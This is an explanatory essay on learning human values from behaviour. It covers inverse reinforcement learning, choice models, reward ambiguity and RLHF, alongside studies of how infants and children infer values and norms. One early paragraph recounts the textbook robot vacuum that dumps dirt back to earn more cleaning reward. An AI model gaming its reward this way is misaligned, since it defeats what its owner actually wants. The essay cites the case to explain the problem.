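# Learning human values from observed behaviour, and what changes when the people observed are children

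## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from evidence, instead of having a programmer specify it all. Its best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a system watches someone act and infers the wants that would explain the actions. Children do something similar when they pick up what a household cares about before anyone explains it to them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Culturally-attuned AI* that an AI system working in a community could learn the community's values as a child raised there would, by observation.

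The obvious alternative to learning values from behaviour is to write the objective down, but written objectives leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts a standard textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The owner wants a clean floor, but the robot's best strategy under this rule is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

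Adding rules is of limited help. A system trained on an objective gives no weight to anything the objective omits, so a designer has to specify what to do and also the much larger range of things not to do. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people forget to state these preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. For example, nobody thinks to tell a cleaner not to break the vase. Even a complete list would still need weights. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, for which someone would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

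Behaviour supplies some of the missing information. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of Alice, who probably cares about her vase if it is intact, since otherwise she would probably have broken it by now. Behaviour also varies from place to place in ways that a single written code would miss, which is the main reason Oliveira and colleagues give for preferring observation.

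### A home assistant, two parents and a four-year-old

A hypothetical home assistant with a camera, a microphone and a voice observes two parents and their four-year-old daughter at meals, at play and at bedtime. At dinner the parents hold back the pudding until the girl has eaten her peas. Afterwards she builds a tower, knocks it down and builds it again. At half past seven her father reads two stories and turns off the light, and she asks for a third.

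This invented household raises three questions:

1. What can the assistant learn from the adults? They have settled habits and, mostly, reasons for them, but they are also tired and distracted and sometimes give in.
2. What can it learn from the child? She is still finding out what she likes and how to get it. When she pushes the peas away, she may dislike them, or she may be testing what happens.
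3. What does the assistant's presence do to the child? If it offers to tell the third story itself, it may change what she expects of bedtime, and perhaps what she wants.

Evidence on one of these questions is of little help in answering the others. A system can learn the way a child does without using any data from children. Oliveira and colleagues, for example, collected their data from 300 adults playing an online cooking game. A silent recorder could learn a lot from the girl's play while hardly affecting her, and a talking toy could affect her a lot even if it learned nothing.

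### Reward functions and the inverse problem

AI researchers use "agent" to mean anything that perceives and acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell counts humans, robots, corporations and thermostats as agents, and adds that the word does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. The parents, the girl and the assistant are all agents. A state is a description of the situation at one moment (girl at table, peas on plate, pudding in the kitchen), and an action is something the agent can do there. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action.

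A reward function formally represents what someone wants by giving a number to each situation or action. In an example from Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, for a person enjoying a garden, the number might be positive for smelling a rose (though not for smelling it a hundred times in a row) and negative for pricking a finger on the thorns.

Agents in this framework care about the total over time. The usual formula, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work on sequential decisions in the 1950s, adds up the rewards and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

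total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose eating the peas is worth −1 to the girl, the pudding that follows is worth +3, leaving the table is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Eating the peas is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 in total, which is more than leaving is worth, so she eats them. An observer that scored each action on its own would wrongly conclude that she likes peas. To infer what people want from what they do, the observer has to work out what they were doing it for.

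Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The person being observed is the demonstrator, and the system watching them is the observer. The observer relies on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants produce their actions. Assuming that people act optimally is a strong human model. A more common one today assumes that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

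Imitation learning copies behaviour instead of inferring the values behind it. It fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions, without assuming that the demonstrator is choosing well. For the household, this would yield something like "at half past seven, lights out", which works until the family spends a night at the grandparents' house or the girl has a fever. An observer that had correctly inferred that the parents want her rested would have some basis for deciding what to do in both cases. For this reason, Ng and Russell, in a passage that The Gradient quotes, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

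Economists make the same argument. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and since the rate has hardly varied, past behaviour doesn't directly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car buyers' choices under the existing tax to estimate what they want, then computed what the same buyers would choose under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised tax revenue and cut emissions. But if the estimate of what people want is wrong, the predictions may fail in the unfamiliar situations where they were meant to be useful.

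### Preferences, values, interests and norms

The word "value" has two meanings here. In ordinary use, values are what people consult in a moral dilemma. In economics and AI, value is roughly how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise", as Russell puts it in a passage Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell uses the second meaning and recommends the word "preferences" to avoid confusion, but the confusion has persisted. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and in some papers missing.

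A girl's bedtime can illustrate the differences between preferences, values, interests and social norms. A preference is what a person would choose, and the girl would choose a third story over sleep. A value is what a person holds to be important. Her father values honesty, so he tells her it is late instead of pretending to have lost the book. An interest is what is good for a person whether or not she wants it now, such as sleep. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group behave, and breaking it usually brings some disapproval. One norm in this house is that nobody gets out of bed after the light goes off.

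Reward functions fit preferences best, though not perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies two mismatches. First, the standard kind of reward function scores each moment separately, so it cannot express a wish to keep a promise unless the description of the moment includes the promise. If the father says "three stories tomorrow", tomorrow's description has to record that he said it. Second, a reward function puts everything on one scale, so any option must be better than, worse than or equal to any other. People do not always rank options this way. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life without political freedoms may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal.

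Values fit less well into a reward function. A designer can include honesty as one term and let the observer estimate its weight, but the weight shows only how far honesty gave way to other things, not why. Many values are also hard to detect in a scene. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do, and then whether the action helped them do it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options, while values are supposed to be what the person really cares about. New information can therefore change a preference without changing the value behind it.

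A designer can write a reward function that scores a person's interests, such as sleep and eating vegetables, but those interests are hard to learn from behaviour because choices are a poor guide to what is good for the chooser. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives several reasons: people may not know the consequences of their choices, may suffer from addiction, may discount the future too steeply, or may want little because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person clicking on a link that does them no good and reflects nothing they care about. Both works discuss adults, but a four-year-old's choices at bedtime are also a poor guide to how much sleep she needs.

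A reward function can represent a norm as a penalty for breaking it, but a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty, whereas people treat some rules as binding whatever they would gain by breaking them. Gabriel suspects that it may be difficult to guarantee respect for rights in systems that learn and decide mainly by optimising. Behaviour also doesn't show why people comply. The observed behaviour is the same whether a girl stays in bed because she fears a scolding or because she is sleepy.

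Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning reward functions is suited mainly to narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. That seems right for the household. The assistant might learn an adequate reward function for how the parents like the kitchen left at night, but probably not for how they want to raise their daughter.

### Learning a value without adopting it

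An assistant that watches the parents each morning and correctly learns that they want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this problem as easy to fix by giving the machine the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The machine then treats what it learns as information about how to meet that objective, so it makes coffee for the parents without wanting any itself.

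The opening post of *Help understanding preferences and evil*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes a common worry that because people lie, steal and cheat, a machine that learns from them will learn to do the same. One reply relies on the same distinction, since knowing about a behaviour differs from being inclined to it. A system that has watched a bicycle thief may predict that he will choose the unlocked bicycle, and that prediction is as useful to the police as to the thief.

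This answer is correct but incomplete. A machine whose fixed objective is to satisfy the thief's preferences will still help him steal the bicycle, even though it does not want the bicycle itself. The designers therefore have to decide whose preferences count and which preferences the machine should refuse to serve, and they cannot settle this by observing people's behaviour. Gabriel attributes this to the gap between facts and values: what people do cannot establish what they ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for the approach.

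An assistant that accurately predicts what a child wants must still decide what to do with that prediction. If it predicts that a girl wants a third bedtime story, it could read her one, tell her parents, or stay quiet. A company that profits from long conversations could use the same prediction to keep her talking past her bedtime.

### From a 1998 abstract to today's assistants

Economists were inferring wants from sequences of choices by the 1980s, but the machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In 2000 Ng and Russell supplied algorithms and warned that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used the idea to learn tasks from an expert's demonstrations, and gave driving as an example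 of a task whose reward is hard to write down. Work from 2007 and 2008 allowed for demonstrators who make mistakes, and in 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the passive observer with a partner whom the human has a reason to teach. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of came in 2024, when researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Chat assistants use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues developed in 2017 and Ouyang and colleagues applied to language models in 2022. People compare a system's outputs, researchers fit a reward function to their choices, and the system trains to score well on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this method shares IRL's central assumption, that human choices approximately maximise some reward. But the evidence is quite different,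 because a rater knows that the choice is a message to the machine, while a father turning off a bedroom light is only trying to get his daughter to sleep.

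## How a reward function is computed from behaviour

To work out what a parent wants, the home assistant needs a set of candidate reward functions, a human model that gives the probability of each action under each candidate, and a record of the parent's actions. The assistant then assigns more probability to the candidates under which those actions were more likely, and less to the others.

### The choice rule

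The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer computes exp(β Q) for every available action and divides each result by the total.

Q(s,a) is the total value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards:

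Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

For the girl at dinner, Q is 1.7 for eating the peas, counting the pudding that follows, and 0 for leaving the table. If β is 1, she eats the peas with probability e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0), or about 0.85.

The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule describes someone who fails to pick the best option, not someone who is still learning which option is best.

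The formula has more than one justification. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well, so a poor choice is an error. Economists usually assume that the person chose correctly for reasons the observer couldn't see. For example, a parent who normally gives up the last slice of bread may keep it one day because they missed lunch. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' version, under its standard assumptions, gives the same choice probabilities as a machine-learning version in which people have a built-in taste for varying what they do. The observer therefore can't tell from any record of behaviour which of these two versions is right, and so can't learn from it whether an odd choice had a hidden reason.

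### One slice of bread

A parent gives the last slice of bread to the child. The assistant considers two candidates. Under reward A, the parent's own eating is worth 1 and the child's eating is worth 0. Under reward B, the parent's own eating is worth 1 and the child's is worth 2. Nothing follows from the choice, so Q is just the immediate reward. With β = 1:

P(give | A) = e^0 / (e^0 + e^1) ≈ 0.27

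P(give | B) = e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) ≈ 0.73

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a belief about the parent:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is what the assistant believed beforehand. If it thought A and B equally likely, its belief in B after one gift is 0.73. Each further gift multiplies the odds on B by about 2.7, so after three gifts the odds are about 20 to 1 and the belief is about 0.95. Each morning the parent keeps the slice cancels one gift. The prior matters most when there is little data. An assistant that started with a belief of only 0.10 in B would raise it to 0.23 after one gift.

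If the assistant instead assumes β = 5, a single gift gives odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of B, the same odds it would reach after five such breakfasts with β = 1. With β = 0, it would learn nothing however long it watched. An observer that sets β too high can therefore become almost certain about a parent's priorities from one absent-minded act.

One remedy is to fit β to the person instead of using a default value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people who undervalued later rewards. Fitting β substantially improved the inferred reward when these people compared two courses of action, unless they were too short-sighted for the reward to be recovered. When they pressed a stop button instead, the improvement was slight and not significant. Fitting β also requires outside information, because behaviour alone cannot determine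 both how rational people are and what they want.

### The main families of algorithms

Two candidates are enough for a slice of bread. A household has thousands of possible situations, and a reward function can give each of them a different number. Most methods simplify this by describing situations with a short list of features, such as hours of sleep, peas eaten and quarrels, and giving each feature a weight. The reward is then the weighted sum. Methods differ in what they need and in what they deliver:

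| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | Pairs of situations and actions | A policy |
| Maximum margin | Demonstrations, features, a model of what each action leads to | One reward function |
| Feature matching | Demonstrations, features, a way to compute good policies for a given reward | A policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator |
| Bayesian IRL | Demonstrations, a model of what each action leads to, a prior, β | A probability for every candidate reward function |
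| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrations, features, a model of what each action leads to | One set of weights, and a probability for every course of action |
| Deep and adversarial IRL | Demonstrations and usually a simulator to practise in | A neural network for the policy, the reward or both |

According to The Gradient, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, and therefore optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added two tie-breakers to their original algorithms. One favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action by the largest margin, and the other favours small rewards that are zero in most situations.

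Abbeel and Ng kept the margin but did not try to find the true reward. Their algorithm measures how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time. It then looks for reward weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the set and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. If the total reward is a weighted sum of the feature totals, two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights, so the system can match the expert's performance even if the expert's true weights remain unknown.

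Abbeel and Ng tested this in a highway simulator, where one of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The system learned all five. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for a driver who was trying to hit other cars. For a third driver, who stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else, the weight was slightly positive, although this driver had no interest in crashing. Abbeel and Ng offer no guarantee about the weights, and this case illustrates why they should not be read as the driver's values.

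The same work compared this approach with copying. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, one copying method repeated whatever the expert had done in each square and moved at random in squares the expert had never visited. It needed far more demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, because copying requires an example for nearly every situation, while a few reward weights apply to the whole grid.

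**Bayesian IRL.** Ramachandran and Amir apply the bread calculation to whole reward functions. There are too many candidates to list, so their algorithm takes a random walk between neighbouring reward functions, favouring those that better explain the data. The share of time it spends in each region approximates the probability of the reward functions there. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an assistant minimises its expected loss by using the policy that is best for the average of these reward functions, weighted by probability.

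The Bayesian approach has the advantage of reporting uncertainty. If an assistant returns only a single reward function, its answer doesn't show whether it has observed one breakfast or a year of them. The Bayesian approach also makes assumptions explicit. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are near zero. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, even though the simulated demonstrators were imperfect. But it assumes that the demonstrator is not exploring and follows the same policy throughout, which fits a parent at breakfast better than a four-year-old with a new toy.

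**Maximum-entropy IRL.** Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, so matching the totals does not determine a single policy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over courses of action that matches the totals and has the highest entropy, meaning it is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. To find the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrator's feature totals with those expected under its current weights, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

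The maximum-entropy rule resembles the Boltzmann rule, but it applies to whole paths instead of single actions, which can change the probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A rule applied at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy rule gives each route a third.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77% for the junction-by-junction rule and 75% for a maximum-margin method. The differences were statistically significant but small, and predicting the fastest route scored 72%. Rawat and Rust note that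 the 2008 version is biased towards risky choices when outcomes are uncertain. A revised version from 2010 fixed this, and it is nearly identical to the model economists had used since the 1980s.

**Deep and adversarial IRL.** Deep methods represent the reward with a neural network, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the system's, and the other learns a policy that the discriminator can't tell from the demonstrator's. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is a sophisticated form of copying, and its training signal depends on the environment it was trained in. A later version, adversarial IRL (AIRL), is designed to separate a reward that can be used elsewhere from everything specific to that environment. Rawat and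 Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. The GAIL policy failed completely, while a system using the reward from AIRL learned a new way to crawl.

Kang, however, shows that even if adversarial training works perfectly and every action has a predictable result, the discriminator recovers only how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, which simpler methods can estimate directly from the data. Inferring a reward from these likelihoods requires further conditions, such as that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action taken. This condition fails for someone who dislikes the act of eating peas rather than the state of having eaten them.

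### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the human model is exactly right and the record of behaviour is endless. The observer still can't determine a unique reward function. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula shows what the record contains:

log [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β × [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

If a parent gives the bread away on 73% of mornings, an observer can infer only that β times the difference in reward between giving and keeping is about 1. With β = 1, the rewards for keeping and giving could be 1 and 2, 0 and 1, or 101 and 102, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. The observer also can't separate the scale of the rewards from β, since a difference of 10 with β = 0.1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of 1 with β = 1. If the observer instead assumes that the parent always chooses the option with the highest reward, any positive multiple of a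 reward function that fits will also fit.

A less obvious ambiguity appears once actions have consequences. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward as follows:

new r(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds reward when a person reaches a situation and subtracts it when they move on. The net amount depends only on where they started, so it can't affect their choices.

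The peas and pudding show how misleading this can be. Assume for now that the girl already knows what she likes, that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 3 when she has finished her peas and is waiting for pudding, and 0 otherwise. Shaping turns the original reward function into a very different one:

| | Eat the peas | Leave the table | Eat the pudding | Refuse the pudding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
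| Shaped reward | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In the top row, the girl dislikes peas and eats them to get the pudding. In the bottom row, she likes peas, gets no reward from pudding, and would hate to refuse it, perhaps because her grandmother made it. Both rows predict the same behaviour at every step, for any β. An observer who takes the later pudding into account, as a good observer should, still can't tell which row is correct.

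Kang sets out a theorem that shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind when the observer knows the discount factor, β and what each action leads to. Economists proved it in 2002 and machine-learning researchers in 2021. Adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping, with the same Φ everywhere. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general environments and adds that an observer can learn nothing from behaviour about the rewards of situations and actions that never occur.

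One solution is to choose a single reward from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule, which gives researchers a well-defined quantity to estimate. But the rule is a mathematical convention, so there is no particular reason to expect the reward it selects to match what the girl wants.

Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every situation, and can then calculate all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change. In the example, setting the rewards for leaving the table and refusing the pudding to zero selects the top row. If the girl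 is worried about her grandmother's feelings, that row is wrong, and no one could tell from the data. Rawat and Rust's warning therefore seems more important than Kang's point when the inferred reward will be used in a new situation.

### Watching people in more than one environment

An evening with peas but no pudding would help to tell the two reward functions apart. If the girl knows that no pudding is coming, the original reward predicts that she will usually leave the peas (−1 for eating them against 0 for leaving them), and the shaped reward predicts that she will usually eat them (1.7 against 0). Their predictions matched before only because peas always led to pudding.

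Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing behaviour in two environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. More observations of ordinary dinners would not have the same effect, and neither would a change that leaves the consequences of actions the same, such as serving the pudding in a different bowl.

The observer may be able to choose which environments to use. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can ask an expert to demonstrate a task under different conditions. The learner first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. In each later round, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the still uncertain parts of the reward that matter for acting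 well elsewhere. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments are available. In environments outside that set, some error may remain however much data the learner collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

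These guarantees assume that the learner knows the relevant features and how noisy the expert's choices are, and they weaken as the expert departs from the assumed model. The method also suits a robotics lab better than a home. A lab can easily change an object's weight or friction between demonstrations, but a home assistant would mostly have to wait for unusual evenings, since cancelling the girl's pudding to see what she does would amount to experimenting on her.

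Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions don't require the extra evidence, because they are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. For example, if the parents offer a sticker of known value for eating the peas, and still serve pudding afterwards, the original and shaped rewards predict the same response. The ambiguity matters when the links between actions and consequences change.

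### The same choice rule in language-model training

Companies that train chat assistants on human feedback rely on the same formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard model of how a rater chooses between two answers, named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. For answers with rewards r₁ and r₂, it can be written as:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

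This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β set to 1. When one answer is one point better than the other, a rater prefers it 73% of the time, just as the parent under reward B gives away the bread 73% of the time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalizes the connection by treating demonstrations and comparisons as choices from different sets, since a demonstrator chooses from all possible courses of action and a rater chooses from two.

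To build the reward model, developers typically take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. They then adjust the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, a standard tool in economics. Like most of the IRL methods above, this method returns one reward function rather than a range of plausible ones.

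A reward function learned from comparisons also has an undetermined constant for each question, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to that question changes none of the predicted choices. If raters only compare answers to the same question, the scores can't be used to compare answers to different questions.

The model also requires raters' choices to be consistent with one another. Suppose they prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. A then scores one point above B and two above C, so they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single set of scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C, and C back to A. When raters look more carefully at some pairs than at others, the sum generally isn't zero. If these raters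 rush the comparison of A and C and prefer A only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

The fitting procedure finds the scores that best match the raters' choices, so developers still get a score for every answer even when the match is imperfect. A small gap between two scores may mean that raters found the answers equally good, barely read them, or disagreed. If half the raters strongly prefer the short answer and the other half the long one, the model gives both answers the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

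## How young children work out values and norms by watching

A child working out what her parents care about faces the same inverse problem as the home assistant, and she is not given a list of features or a value for β. Psychologists have proposed that she solves it in much the same way. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that from infancy people assume others choose whatever brings the greatest reward after subtracting the cost of getting it.

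### Rewards minus costs

The naive utility calculus gives every plan a utility:

U = R − C

R is the reward a person expects from reaching a goal, and C is the cost of the actions needed to reach it. The person picks the plan with the highest utility, R − C, and does nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. A child who assumes this can use Bayes' rule to work back from an action to the rewards and costs behind it. If her father climbs two flights of stairs at bedtime to fetch a toy rabbit, she can infer that the rabbit is worth the climb to him. She can also infer that the newspaper isn't worth the walk if he won't get off the sofa for it.

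In IRL terms, the calculus is the child's human model. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reviews the idea that all reasoning about other people's minds is a form of IRL. Two very different reward functions explained the peas and the pudding equally well, but the child's model includes an extra assumption that helps choose between them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that behaviour can have more than one such explanation, and propose that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, dropping this assumption only when it can't explain what they see. A child using this default would infer that the girl dislikes peas and eats them to get the pudding. The inference may be wrong, but the default allows a child to reach a conclusion from very little evidence.

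The calculus also applies when people don't know what they are getting, because it concerns the reward they expect. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets that both chose a rambutan, a tropical fruit, over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children correctly identified it as the one that had never seen these fruits. The Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir cannot make this inference, since it assumes that the demonstrator has finished exploring.

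Older children can distinguish what someone likes from what is convenient. In another of the experiments, a puppet chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds said that it preferred crackers, although counting its choices alone would suggest that it liked both equally. Two-year-olds consider effort when they judge character. After two puppets refused to help a parent work a musical toy, toddlers judged the puppet that had earlier struggled with the toy to be nicer than the one that had found it easy.

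Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the calculus as a theory of how people explain behaviour, which doesn't imply that people actually maximise utility. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but good enough for everyday life. The calculus also covers only deliberate acts, and much of what a child sees at home is habit.

### Ten-month-olds and the height of a wall

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants make this kind of inference before they can walk. The researchers showed 80 ten-month-olds animations of a circle that could approach either a square or a triangle. In the first experiment, each time the circle set off, a wall fell in its path. The circle jumped a low wall to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped a medium wall to reach the triangle but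 turned back at a high one.

Suppose jumping the three walls takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. Reaching the square is worth between 1 and 2 units to the circle, and reaching the triangle between 2 and 3, so the circle should choose the triangle when nothing is in the way. Counting how often the circle approached or refused each target would not give this answer, because the counts were equal. When the walls were gone, infants looked for an average of 28 seconds if the circle went to the square and 22 seconds if it went to the triangle. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise.

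A higher wall also requires a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have been tracking distance or speed. Liu and colleagues therefore used ramps of different steepness in a second experiment and trenches of different widths in a third. Infants again looked longer at the unexpected choice, for 31 seconds rather than 27 with the ramps and 23 rather than 17 with the trenches. Only one of the computational models the researchers compared, the one with abstract costs and rewards, accounted for all these results and earlier ones.

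The infants showed that they could rank two goals, but not that they could estimate how much each was worth, and the only drawback to pursuing a goal in these experiments was physical effort. *Dangerous Ground*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other people's plans. A bigger worry is the use of looking time as the measure. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that infants look longer both at events that break their expectations and at events that merely look new. Liu and colleagues guarded against this fairly well, since their final scenes differed only in which target the circle approached.

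### Copying an odd action

In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported what looked like similar reasoning in infants' own actions. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult light a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% later tried to light it with their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she had been holding a blanket around herself. The researchers called this rational imitation because the infants seemed to infer that the adult had a reason for using her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were full.

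Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first obtained the same pattern, with 71% of infants using their heads after the adult's hands had been free and 29% after her hands had been occupied with a blanket. They suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants, so with a new group the adult wore it throughout five minutes of play before the demonstration. These infants had more time to notice that her hands were occupied, so if they imitated rationally, few should have used their heads. Instead, 73% did. The groups were small, at 14 or 15 infants each, but a difference of this size is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

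Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found that nearly half of 63 infants copied the head touch from memory, with no significant difference between those who saw the adult's hands and those who saw them covered. The experimenters gave no sign of being cold, so the infants may not have understood why the hands were under a blanket. A rival theory is that infants copy a posture more readily when it matches their own, with hands resting on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, dispute the evidence for this theory, which also doesn't explain the results from infants who had got used to the blanket. It is well established that infants copy and remember strange actions, but much less clear that they weigh the adult's reasons first.

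Older children copy even steps that achieve nothing. In a typical experiment, an adult taps a puzzle box a few times before opening it, and the child taps it too. Psychologists call this overimitation and have found it in three- and five-year-olds and among Bushman children in the Kalahari. Under the naive utility calculus, a useless step takes effort and brings no reward, so a child who copies it may believe that the step matters in itself or that this is how people do it.

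### From one deliberate act to a rule

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested the second possibility in two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult took objects out of a bag and did something pointless with them, such as pushing a snail shell along with a piece of wood. A puppet then did much the same thing in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

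Some children saw the adult look at them and demonstrate the action. Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!" In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, so nothing about them suggested a proper use. Each child had four chances to object, and the table gives the average number of times they did:

| | Adult demonstrates to the child | Stranger acts on purpose | Stranger acts by accident |
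|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Children objected significantly more after deliberate acts than after accidents, and about as often after watching a stranger as after a demonstration. So they took intention into account and could infer a rule without being taught it. Most of the time, though, they let the puppet carry on, perhaps because some were shy. Schmidt and colleagues don't think children turn every deliberate act into a rule. The actions in this study had no purpose beyond themselves, so children could read them as "how it's done".

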